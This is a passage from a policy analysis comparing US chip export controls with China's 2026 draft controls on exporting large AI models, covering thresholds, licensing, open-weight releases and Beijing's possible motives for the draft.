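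Evidence from Chinese developers is more direct. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The forecast comes from unnamed sources and describes the worst case. Still, it suggests that Moonshot has relied heavily on rented foreign chips and that closing off that access would slow its releases.

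China's own chips have not filled the gap. Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and 2 percent as much in 2027. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and outperforms Nvidia's previous-generation 72-chip rack, but it uses about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity but is short of the factories and memory it would need to build such systems in large numbers.

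Developers have also learned to get more out of limited computing power. They reduce the arithmetic by using only some of a model's parameters on each token, and distillation lets them benefit partly from computing that a competitor paid for.

### The argument over them

Supporters of the controls focus on computing power because it is the one ingredient of AI that a government can physically withhold. Researchers move between countries and ideas appear in published papers, but only a few companies can make the best chips, and all of them depend on American technology or on allied suppliers. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Even a lead measured in months could matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where the first country with a new ability can find and repair its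 own weaknesses before others exploit them.

Huang has made the best-known case against the controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He argues that they give Huawei a protected market and the income to improve, while Chinese developers who could have stayed dependent on American chips learn to do without them. Nvidia stands to gain billions of dollars if his argument prevails, but others without that financial interest share his concern.

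Huang's argument is weak because Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and has discouraged companies from buying American chips even when Washington would allow the sale. China would probably have tried to replace Nvidia without the controls. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to join that effort, but the limits on equipment made it harder for them to succeed. If McGuire's figures are about right, the equipment limits have had the larger effect so far, and each H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power without doing much to slow Huawei.

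The controls' supporters have more trouble explaining Kimi K3. If Moonshot trained it on legal chips and its own ideas, then four years of controls did not stop a Chinese company from coming close to the leading American companies. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot needed restricted chips and an American model to do it, which suggests that the controls do constrain Chinese companies but that Washington has enforced them badly. The second reading is more favorable to the policy, but it depends on evidence that the White House has not published.

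## How do controls on models differ from controls on chips?

US chip controls restrict a product that a few companies make in very expensive factories, while the Chinese draft would restrict AI models, which are files that anyone who has them can copy in hours. This explains much of the difference between the two regimes, but some of it comes from choices that each government could have made differently.

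| | US chip controls | China's draft model controls |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Advanced AI chips, fast memory, chipmaking equipment | The largest models, plus some agents, chip designs and cluster technology |
| Copying | Every chip has to come out of a factory | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Target | China above all, some other countries, listed companies | Every foreign destination |
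| Threshold | Processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten |
| Licensing | Case-by-case review up to about the H200, refusal above it | Automatic licence for some exports, ordinary licence for others, a ban on prohibited technology |
| Reach abroad | Foreign-made chips that depend on US technology; Chinese-owned buyers in other countries; some remote use since November 2026 | Transfers out of China, including sales of a technology's owner to foreigners |
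| Main exceptions | Chips below the thresholds | API and app access, lightweight versions on users' devices, technology already public |
| Enforcement | Entity List, customs checks, prosecution | Registration, licences and the state's power over companies in China |

### What copying changes

AKE Group's *China* (2026), a note by a British risk consultancy, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, an ordinary one-gigabit connection could carry the weights in a little over six hours. Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice that it has happened.

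Chip controls can work even if some chips get through. If customs officers and prosecutors stop most smuggled servers, buyers end up with fewer chips than they wanted and have to smuggle again when the next generation comes out. A control on a particular model has to stop every unauthorized transfer, because a single recipient can copy the model for everyone else.

Models age quickly, so a government that cannot recall one can still limit the damage by withholding its successor. The need for hardware also limits the damage, because weights are useless without it. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to hold K3 at one byte per parameter. Webster notes that people can in theory run open models privately, but the most capable ones may need millions of dollars' worth of equipment. US chip controls therefore restrict the use of models as well as their training. China's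 draft gives Beijing no comparable control over what foreigners do with a model once they have it.

### How far the rules reach

Washington can control a chip made in Taiwan and sold from Malaysia because nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American technology. The Chinese ministry, in the answers published by 央视新闻, considers only whether a restricted technology moves out of China.

Controls on exports from China leave a gap for models trained abroad. If a Chinese company trains a model on rented servers in Malaysia and never brings the weights to China, the finished weights never leave China. The company probably sent training code and data abroad earlier, and the ministry could treat that as the export, but it has not said so publicly. The withdrawn American rule on model weights reached further, applying to weights developed with US-origin chips wherever the producer was, according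 to a summary by Caixin Global (2025).

US policy may unintentionally bring more Chinese AI training under Beijing's draft controls. The Business Times reported that the November chip rule might cut off developers such as Moonshot from the computing they use abroad. If it does, they will have to train in China, where the draft clearly applies.

The ministry has not said what a foreign licensee may do with a Chinese model after receiving it. China's suspended rare-earth controls were written to apply to products even after they left China. The AI draft has no known equivalent, so Beijing would have to rely on licence conditions and the Chinese company's contract with the licensee.

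Enforcement differs for the same reason. The people who break US chip controls are often foreigners in third countries, and the US government usually blacklists or prosecutes them. Commentators have proposed the same kinds of measures against distillation, according to an article in Lawfare. The article argues that tighter export controls would backfire, because companies short of resources have more reason to align with the Chinese government's priorities.

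To control models, Beijing mostly has to police its own companies, which is easier than controlling chips. One example, recounted by 荣, is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and in December that year Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 they ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Officials relied on foreign-investment review rather than the catalogue, but the case suggests that moving to Singapore does not put a company out of Beijing's reach.

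The state can also check for an export licence when a foreign customer pays. For solar technology, the ministry said exporters would use their licence to complete foreign exchange, banking, tax and customs formalities. If AI exports work the same way, a developer without a licence will find it hard to collect a fee from a foreign customer. The check would not affect free releases, because they involve no payment.

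### Why 10^26?

The draft's compute threshold, 10^26 operations, also appears in several American rules. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than that amount and to share the results of safety tests. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used the same threshold for closed models in its AI Diffusion rule, and a week later Trump revoked Biden's order. California and New York have since used the threshold to define frontier models in their safety laws.

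CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at about 10^25 FLOP, the threshold the European Union chose for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. In 2023, US officials set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, so it applied to the next generation of models and not to those already on the market.

China's ministries are not known to have explained why they chose this threshold. They probably borrowed it, since they said they had consulted common international practice. The match could also be a coincidence, because officials looking for a round number are likely to choose a power of ten. Using a familiar threshold has a practical advantage, since lawyers and engineers have had three years to work out how to estimate whether a model reaches it.

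In the United States, the same figure applied, or was about to apply, to the leading companies' best models, but the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that no Chinese model released so far exceeds it.

### What the thresholds catch

The six-operations estimate of training compute shows why, once it counts only a model's active parameters, the ones that help to process a given token:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

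During training, the computer does about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers have relied heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs. These divide a model into many parts and use only a few for each token.

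Take a model with 2 trillion parameters in total, of which 100 billion are active on each token, and train it on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

That is about a quarter of the threshold. The developer would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with the same design. The draft would still restrict the model because it has 2 trillion parameters.

Real models can fall much further short of the threshold. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3 percent of the threshold. At 40 percent of their peak speed, a fairly typical rate, the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used would need almost four years to perform 10^26 operations.

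US chip controls partly explain why the compute test catches so little and the size test catches more. Chan told the committee that Chinese companies turned to efficient designs partly because they could not get enough good chips. A model with such a design can exceed 2 trillion parameters with a modest amount of training compute.

In the Associated Press, Chan Ho-him named two models over the size threshold, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max. 荣 adds a third, ERNIE 5.0, from the search company Baidu. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under the threshold.

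A developer could easily stay under the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just short of the American thresholds. The top-ten test makes this less useful. According to the partial translation in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a note in the draft's annex defines the test as ranking in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. 荣 counts DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the top ten, so the draft would restrict it, even though it is under the parameter limit, if DeepSeek had not already published the weights.

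The words "at the time of export" specify when officials should check the rankings, but they make planning harder. A company could sign a contract for a model ranked twelfth and find by the delivery date that it needs a licence, because two competitors have withdrawn their higher-ranked models.

The three tests also differ in how easily an inspector could check them. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters in minutes. Officials could not tell from the file how much computing went into the model, so they would need the developer's records and would have to decide what to count. The formula above covers the first and usually longest stage of training. Developers then often use a lot of additional computing to teach the model to reason and use tools by trial and error. The condition as 荣 quotes it gives only a total number of operations, so a model near the threshold could fall on either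 side depending on whether the later stages count.

For a chip, by contrast, a laboratory can measure the speed, and every unit of the same product gives nearly the same result.

### One model in four cases

The table shows how the rules as drafted would apply to four hypothetical transactions involving ERNIE 5.0, with a shipment of chips for comparison. The draft exempts public technology, but 荣 notes that Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, so the exemption does not apply to it. Kimi K3 would illustrate the licensing less well because its weights are already public.

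| Transaction | What crosses the border | Permission needed | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign company uses ERNIE through an API | Questions and answers | None under the draft | Baidu can close the account |
| Baidu runs ERNIE on its own cloud in Singapore | Weights, on Baidu's machines | Probably an automatic licence | Baidu can delete the weights |
| Baidu licenses ERNIE to a foreign bank, which runs it | Weights, on the bank's machines | Ordinary licence | Contract terms, which are hard to police |
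| Baidu publishes the weights | Weights, for anyone | Automatic licence | None |
| Nvidia sells 10,000 H200s to a Chinese company | Chips | US licence, and China's consent to the import | The US can block repairs and later sales |

API access keeps the weights in China, but a competitor could still copy some of ERNIE's capabilities through distillation, by training its own model on ERNIE's answers. The draft would not prevent this.

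The Singapore case depends on what "own cloud" means. Baidu might own the servers but rent the building from a local firm, or rent the servers too. The ministry's wording lets officials decide which of these arrangements count.

Licensing the model to the bank would be slowest. Under China's regulations on technology exports, the exporter of a restricted technology first applies for a letter of intent, and officials have 30 working days to decide. The company cannot begin substantive negotiations until it has that letter. After signing the contract, it applies for the export licence, which can take another 15 working days. The two reviews can take about nine weeks in total, and a bank that can download a rival's open-weight model the same day may not wait.

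An open release would get faster treatment than the sale to the bank, even though the bank is one known customer and a public release reaches everyone, including hostile armies and criminals. This would be backwards if the ministries only wanted to stop dangerous models from spreading, but it makes more sense if they also want foreigners to adopt Chinese models and mainly need advance notice of releases, with a chance to stop the occasional one that worries them.

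The H200s would go through more checks than any of the ERNIE transactions. Nvidia would have to meet the American conditions of January 2026, assuming the November rule left that path open, and then China would have to let the chips in. If the sale went through, 10,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in a little under ten months. A single order licensed by Washington might therefore supply the chips to train the first Chinese model to reach Beijing's compute threshold.

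### Does the draft end large open-weight releases?

Much of the foreign alarm about the draft concerned downloadable models. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that the proposal was raising fears that Beijing might "pull the plug" on tools that many start-ups and research institutions now depend on. She thought Beijing was not shutting off the supply now but was making clear that it could.

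A shutdown would affect many people. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, says that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the hosting site Hugging Face.

荣 argues that open models will escape any real restriction. The announcement excludes technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, which exempts the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The argument holds for those models, since a licence requirement could not withdraw them anyway. It may not hold for their successors, which would need an automatic licence before release. Token Runner reads the text the same way.

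The dispute is therefore about how an automatic licence would work in practice. Chinese trade law already has automatic licences for some goods. The government uses them to monitor trade and must grant them when a trader applies properly. If the same guarantee covers open releases, the rule will have little effect on developers.

But companies may trade those goods freely, while a model above the thresholds would be a restricted technology, which officials may refuse to let companies export. The draft does not clearly exempt open releases from that power. It also contains no evident exception for models trained on core data, whose export it would prohibit. A developer that had used such data, perhaps in work for a power company or a ministry, probably could not publish the model at all.

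In August, two months before the draft, Webster pointed out that the Chinese government could already stop companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". It had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. On that view, the licence would give Beijing a formal procedure for using a power it already had, and would matter less than any change in how officials see the risk.

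Webster thought that growing ability to carry out cyberattacks could change it. He doubted that fear of domestic dissent would, because people in China who used an open model against the government would still have to go online through heavily monitored networks. He also warned against reading too much into Xi's call in July to "encourage open source and openness", because the next point in the speech was about security and control. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, has said Beijing's signals point towards tiered rules for open-weight models. The draft fits that description, with no licence for smaller models, an automatic one for the largest and a ban for those trained on the most sensitive data.

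Blocking open releases would also hurt Chinese developers, and the exemption for APIs would not undo the harm. A company that serves a model to millions of foreign customers needs a great many chips, while one that publishes the weights lets customers run it on their own chips. Webster notes that Chinese developers' limited access to chips makes it hard for them to serve users while also training their next models. The Jamestown Foundation adds that open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly offsets the US controls. A strict licensing policy would push companies towards API sales just as Washington was making that business harder.

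Developers' actions in the weeks after 16 October modestly support the milder reading. The weights of GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, were available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). On 23 October, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange the registration that ChinaTechNews had reported from a state-media account, and said the registration covered some of its models.

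So Beijing did not use the interim registration to freeze open releases, but no licence requirement was in force then. A better test will come if the ministries adopt the draft and a developer then applies to publish a new model with more than 2 trillion parameters, particularly one that is good at breaking into computers. A quick approval would suggest that Thorbecke's "yet" was too cautious. Even a few months' delay would do real harm, because a competitor may have released something better by then.

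### Does the draft mirror US policy?

Comparisons between Chinese and US controls on AI models predate the draft. On 7 July Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on AI models. Two days later FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, described the idea as mirroring the US controls on Anthropic's models, which Washington had already lifted. China's commerce ministry invites a broader comparison by saying that all major economies control such exports to some degree and that it is following international practice.

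The draft and the Anthropic order both reflect concern about the use of AI in cyberattacks, but they are nearly opposite in most other ways. The order cut foreigners off from models they had been using over the internet, while the draft expressly leaves that kind of access unrestricted. The order also covered foreign employees inside the United States. The Chinese ministry's test is whether technology leaves the country, so a foreign engineer using a restricted model in Hangzhou would apparently not need a licence. Commerce imposed its order by a letter to one company, without the month of public comment that the Chinese ministries allowed.

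The draft also differs from US chip controls. Washington designed those to keep a named rival behind, and they work because American and allied companies dominate the supply. China faces strong competitors in AI models, so a foreign customer who cannot license a Chinese model can usually find another. The draft does borrow some technical language from the chip controls. According to Token Runner, it would restrict design technology for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, a label for a generation of chipmaking. The October 2022 US rule set its threshold for equipment sold to Chinese factories at nearly the same generation.

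The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 is much closer to the Chinese draft. Both have the same compute threshold and similar exemptions for published technology. The draft also sets easier terms for a Chinese company's own overseas cloud, much as the American rule made exceptions for American and allied companies. It promises extra help to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but this benefit is much vaguer than the American exceptions.

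The American rule still differed greatly from China's draft. It had no parameter count, ranking or test based on training data. It let developers publish new weights without a licence, which the draft would not. It also combined the control on weights with limits on how many chips each country could buy. CSIS describes a system that covered hardware, cloud computing access and weight theft, and locked China out entirely. Governments that wanted American chips had a reason to accept American conditions on models. China cannot offer that bargain because it does not have enough advanced chips for its own developers.

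The American policy most like the draft is therefore a rule that Washington abandoned before any company had to comply with it. If China's ministries adopt the draft as written, a Chinese developer will need a licence to publish its largest new model, which US export rules do not require of American developers.

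## Why did China publish the draft when it did?

Chinese officials had been discussing controls on AI models since about June 2026, three months before the Washington summit, so the September agreement with the United States cannot have given them the idea. No official is known to have explained why China published the draft on 16 October, and the reasons for that timing are harder to work out than the reasons for wanting controls.

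### The summer consultations

Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones, and had spent the past month meeting top technology firms (Potkin, 2026). The commerce ministry convened the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai attended, according to Quartz (2026). The talks covered both closed and open-weight models. They had no timetable and might have ended without any new rule.

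Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, a short note for software developers, says the state planning agency was also involved. The options in circulation ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and some may have come from an unofficial proposal by legal scholars.

The Financial Times gave more detail two weeks later, in an article that the Hoover Institution (2026) lists under 21 July. The commerce ministry was asking companies about several measures that might go into the next revision of the catalogue, according to a summary in Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*. Most have a counterpart in the October announcement.

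| Under discussion in July | In the October announcement |
|---|---|
| Limit foreigners' downloads of model weights | Automatic licence or similar easing for open release; published weights exempt |
| Keep online access open | API, app and website access exempt |
| Limit transfers of key training data abroad | Controls on models trained on core or important data |
| Stop foreign plants from making advanced chips to Chinese designs | Some chip design technology restricted, with easier terms for manufacture abroad |
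| Tighten control of foreign acquisitions, for example of agent developers | Registration when a listed technology gets a foreign owner |

The draft is milder on downloads and chip manufacturing than the July proposals were. Companies had warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit the use of their models abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Their lobbying probably had some effect. It is also possible that the people who spoke to reporters in July described the most severe options, which the ministry never intended to adopt.

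By the autumn, outsiders could see roughly where this was heading. On 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable, in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The draft's subject was therefore not a surprise, though its date may have been, and Catherine Thorbecke still called it a "surprise proposal" in her column for The Straits Times.

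### Was it a routine revision?

The commerce ministry says nothing special prompted the draft. Cui Fan, a professor of trade at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, supported this in Global Times, saying that the US, the EU, Japan and others also regularly manage technology exports and that adjusting the catalogue had become a routine part of China's system.

A routine draft should resemble earlier ones in timing and content, and this one's timing is fairly ordinary. The ministries published the previous two drafts on 30 December 2022 and 2 January 2025, but the catalogue has no fixed schedule, so an October date is not out of place. This draft came 15 months after the last final revision, while the January 2025 draft came about 12 months after the revision before it. The comment period was about a month, as before.

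The contents are much less ordinary. The 2023 revision mostly deleted or modified entries, according to the law firm Covington (2023), while the new draft adds 40 and is not known to delete any. The ministries also imposed the interim registration immediately, which they are not known to have done with the two earlier drafts. In a routine revision, companies can comment on the draft and carry on with their business, but this time they had to report deals already under way.

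The ministry so often says that its drafts target no particular country that the assurance proves little. Li reported for the technology news site JW Insights that in February 2023 a ministry spokeswoman said the revision then under way did not target a specific industry. In January 2025 another spokesperson said the same about both industries and countries, according to Global Times' *Adjustments to China's tech export ban catalogue* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 draft came a month after China had banned exports of three metals to the United States in response to new US listings of Chinese companies. China also restricted exports to 28 American companies on the day it published that draft.

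The ministry did not name an American measure as the cause, which is more telling because it has been willing to do so before. In June 2026 it put ten US entities on an export restriction list and took measures against 46 US companies in government procurement. At a press conference published on its English-language site (MOFCOM, 2026), it described this as a response to Washington's listing of "Chinese military companies". Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* reports that Cui likewise explained China's October rare-earth controls, in a 2025 post, as a response to the US Affiliates Rule. Neither he nor the ministry tied the 2026 draft to a particular American act.

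"Routine" therefore describes the legal procedure fairly well, but it does not explain why the ministries wanted AI models on the list. The ministry gave other reasons for that.

### Preventing misuse

The ministry's main stated reason for the AI entries is safety. In the answers published by 央视新闻, it said controls would prevent abuse and keep AI under human control, and gave the example of AI that writes and varies malicious code.

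The timing fits this reason fairly well. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that by July, worries about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had already strengthened Chinese efforts to protect domestic AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report on the draft, notes that Mythos also prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. Officials who expected those companies to succeed would have wanted rules in place before they did.

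Export controls on Chinese models cannot protect China from attacks that use American models. They help only if the attackers would otherwise have used Chinese technology, which is plausible for criminals who rely on free models but less so for a rich country's intelligence service.

The draft's contents only partly fit this explanation. The entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities are clearly about misuse. The 2-trillion-parameter test is a crude way to find dangerous models, though larger models tend to be better at hacking. The ministry gave separate reasons for the solar power and biomedicine entries, including the use of solar technology in spacecraft, defence and unmanned equipment. Those may be real security concerns, but they are unrelated to keeping AI under human control.

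Concern about misuse also explains the exemption for APIs better than it explains the easy terms for open release, because a provider can cut off API users. The ministry addressed this gap by naming a second aim, encouraging open-source AI and cooperation. Webster traces this pairing of security and development to a 2014 statement by Xi that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's rules on generative AI likewise require equal emphasis on both. The easy terms are therefore consistent with a sincere concern about safety, but they show that the ministry was unwilling to give up much for it.

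As an interim measure, officials asked exporters to fill in a form. This is harder to reconcile with urgent fears of misuse, because if officials had thought a dangerous export was about to happen, they would have had good reason to ban it at once.

### An answer to Western restrictions?

Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the draft "can be seen as a response" to Western countries' sovereignty requirements on AI, robotics, telecommunications and other key technologies. He thinks China wants to better regulate access to its own technology. "Sovereignty requirements" usually means rules that favour domestic or trusted suppliers, such as those that kept Huawei out of many countries' mobile networks. Su's claim that China is reacting to this long trend is weaker than a claim that it is retaliating for one American rule.

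The draft's timing and terms do not fit retaliation against the United States. The record shows no provocation shortly before 16 October. The most recent serious complaint between the two governments over AI was the American accusation of 8 September about copied models, and Xi had visited Washington since then. The US chip rule could not have been the cause because it came in November, a month after the draft. The draft also applies to every foreign destination, and it exempts the apps and APIs through which many Americans use Chinese AI.

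Imitation is a better explanation. In *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), published on 8 July, the consultancy Trivium China pointed out that the US government was working with leading developers to control the release of dangerous tools such as Mythos, at home and abroad. It concluded that "Beijing wants a similar function." A government with that aim would want to know about a powerful model before release and have a legal way to delay it, but it would not need to hurt anyone. The automatic licence for open releases would give the ministry both the advance notice and the means of delay.

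Washington restricted foreigners' use of two Anthropic models on 12 June, and the Chinese meetings took place in roughly the month before 7 July. Nobody has published the date of the first meeting, so it is unclear whether the American order prompted the talks or only gave the participants something to discuss. Officials may also have been responding to Mythos itself, in which case the two governments were reacting separately to the same technology.

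### Leverage, and the sale of TikTok

Thorbecke saw the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could cut off supply, and wrote that China had spent almost two years "getting the world hooked" on its cheap open models. On this reading, Beijing benefits even if it never refuses a licence, because foreign governments and companies have to consider that it might.

The best precedent is from August 2020, when President Trump was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Microsoft and Oracle were among the interested buyers. On 28 August the ministries revised the catalogue for the first time in 12 years. The update added technologies in fields including gene engineering, 3D printing, AI and aerospace, and took effect the same day, according to VATupdate's *Catalogue of technologies subject to export restrictions and prohibitions updated*. One new entry covered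 personalised recommendations based on data analysis, which TikTok uses to choose the next video.

The entry did not mention TikTok, but Cui Fan, the same professor who called the 2026 draft routine, told Xinhua the next day that ByteDance should consider whether to suspend its negotiations. ByteDance promised to follow the rules, and the sale did not go through. By adding one line to a long and mostly unrelated list, Beijing had gained a veto over a deal Washington was trying to impose. When the two governments settled TikTok's future years later, ByteDance licensed its algorithm to a new American venture rather than selling it.

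In December 2022, the ministries proposed narrowing another broad AI entry from 2020. It covered interfaces that use speech recognition and similar methods, and the proposal limited it to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022). The 2026 thresholds may change too.

The 2020 case shows that the ministries can time a revision to affect a negotiation, but not that they did so in 2026, when the circumstances were different. In 2020, a specific sale had an American deadline, the new entry matched the technology for sale, and the rule applied immediately. In October 2026, no comparable deal is known to have been near completion, and the ministries asked for comments before adopting any prohibition.

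The timing is weak evidence that Beijing published the draft to gain leverage over Washington. If that was the aim, we would expect Beijing to publish before an important meeting and then use the threat in talks. It did publish about a month before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but the autumn was so full of meetings that almost any date would have come shortly before one. The comment period ended four days before the Shenzhen meeting, but that follows from the publication date, because the ministries always allow about 30 days.

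There is no public sign that China then used the draft in the talks, though its negotiators may have raised it privately. The ministries had an obvious opportunity to finalise it in November, when *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Beijing had vowed to take necessary measures against the new American rule. No final version is known to have followed. This delay does not support the leverage theory, but it does not refute it either, because a threat can be more useful while it is pending.

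AI models are also a poor source of leverage, because the draft does not restrict online access or published weights. Solar technology gives Beijing more leverage, since foreign companies that build solar factories often need Chinese equipment and the engineers who install it. That is closer to the control over rare earths that worked so well for China in 2025. But using that leverage could bring the American retaliation that Wendy Cutler warned of.

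### Keeping technology and companies at home

Other reports suggest that officials were worried about losing Chinese technology and start-ups to foreign buyers. The Financial Times emphasized this concern in July, reporting that regulators wanted to stop leading start-ups "from being acquired by the West", in Reuters' summary. Cui similarly complained in Global Times that certain countries were holding back Chinese research while forcing technology transfers, and said the catalogue could keep them from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies.

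This concern predated the June meetings. In April, Chinese agencies ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal. In May, the authorities were requiring people in strategically important AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). Export controls on the technology itself were an obvious next step after these restrictions on a deal and on staff travel.

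The draft covers fields in which Chinese companies are ahead or catching up, as would be expected of a government trying to keep its best companies. It would prohibit companies from exporting the technology for making perovskite solar modules, and Global Times reported that Chinese firms lead the world in perovskite solar cells. Foreign companies agreed to more than $130 billion of licensing deals for new Chinese drugs in 2025. Solar modules and language models are linked by their commercial value rather than by a risk of misuse.

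The exemptions also fit this explanation. They mostly let Chinese companies earn money abroad, for example from API sales or the licensing of cell-therapy platforms, without giving up what they own. The promise to remove technologies that are no longer advanced makes more sense this way too, because an outdated solar process has lost its commercial value, while an outdated way of making a dangerous pathogen is still dangerous.

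The interim registration had to begin immediately to work, because a company that expects to need a licence next year has good reason to sell now. By covering unfinished deals and changes of ownership, the ministry could at least see who was trying to leave before the rules changed. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at the firm BZW, said the registration duty went beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect cross-border investment and corporate deals, particularly in biopharmaceuticals, China Money Network reported.

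The exception for open releases is the main difficulty for the theory that China wants to guard its models against foreign buyers, since anyone can download an openly released model for free. The exception is much easier to explain if China wants to guard companies rather than particular models. A foreigner who downloads weights gets one version of a model, while one who buys the company also gets its engineers, its methods and every later version. Free releases also bring Chinese developers users and reputation abroad.

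A second objection is that Beijing had already stopped the Manus deal without the catalogue. But officials stepped in only after the company had moved and found a buyer. Registration would have alerted the ministry earlier, at least if the move put the technology under a foreign owner.

Retention explains more features of the draft than any other motive proposed, including the choice of solar and biomedicine and the rules on ownership. It is also close to the purpose the ministry gave for the previous revision in its July 2025 answers to reporters, which was national economic security and development interests. Concern about misuse is still needed to explain the entries on malicious code, and the wish for an American-style check on releases helps explain the treatment of the largest models. Officials at several agencies could easily have supported the same list for different reasons. Kendra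 Schaefer, who follows technology policy at Trivium China, said in July that Beijing was balancing the competitiveness of its models, security risk and controllability.

### Why that week?

None of this explains why the ministries published on Friday 16 October and not in August or December. The summer reports show that work was well advanced by late July, but not when the text was finished or who approved it. No later account of the decision is known.

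Xi's visit may have affected the date of the draft, even though it did not cause the draft. Publishing new controls just before he met Trump on 24 September would have embarrassed both sides, and China's National Day holiday took up the first week of October. If officials had a finished draft and wanted to wait until after the visit, mid-October was about the earliest convenient time. In 2025 the commerce ministry announced its rare-earth controls on 9 October, the first working day after the same holiday.

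That account does not require a plan to influence the Shenzhen summit, but the dates fit such a plan equally well. They would also fit an ordinary delay, if the agencies had taken until October to agree on 40 technical descriptions. An internal document or a well-placed official could show which explanation is right. Without such a source, the date is weak evidence for any theory of Beijing's motives, including the popular theory that it was sending Washington a signal.

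## Can the two governments restrict AI exports and still cooperate on safety?

So far the United States and China have restricted AI exports while still cooperating on safety, though the cooperation has required neither to give up much. Each government limits what AI technology the other can obtain, but wants the other to warn it promptly when an AI system gets out of control.

Experts disagree about how much the restrictions hurt the talks, partly because they disagree about what the talks are for. Reporting a runaway AI agent is much easier for a government than accepting a limit on what its companies may build.

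### Chips stay off the agenda

US Trade Representative Greer said the September 2026 talks in New York excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc called these controls the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, so the exclusion was evidently an American condition. The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026) reported that the exclusion was meant to protect the US technological advantage.

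Trump has been less consistent about this than his negotiators. During the Beijing summit in May, Greer said chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first said the issue "didn't come up", then said it had and that "something could happen on that", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

At Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation raised the controls anyway. China's account of the meeting, as translated by Geopolitechs, records its "stern stance" on American restrictions. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives a similar account. Both accounts simplify a little, because the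 Chinese delegation also included people from the science and industry ministries.

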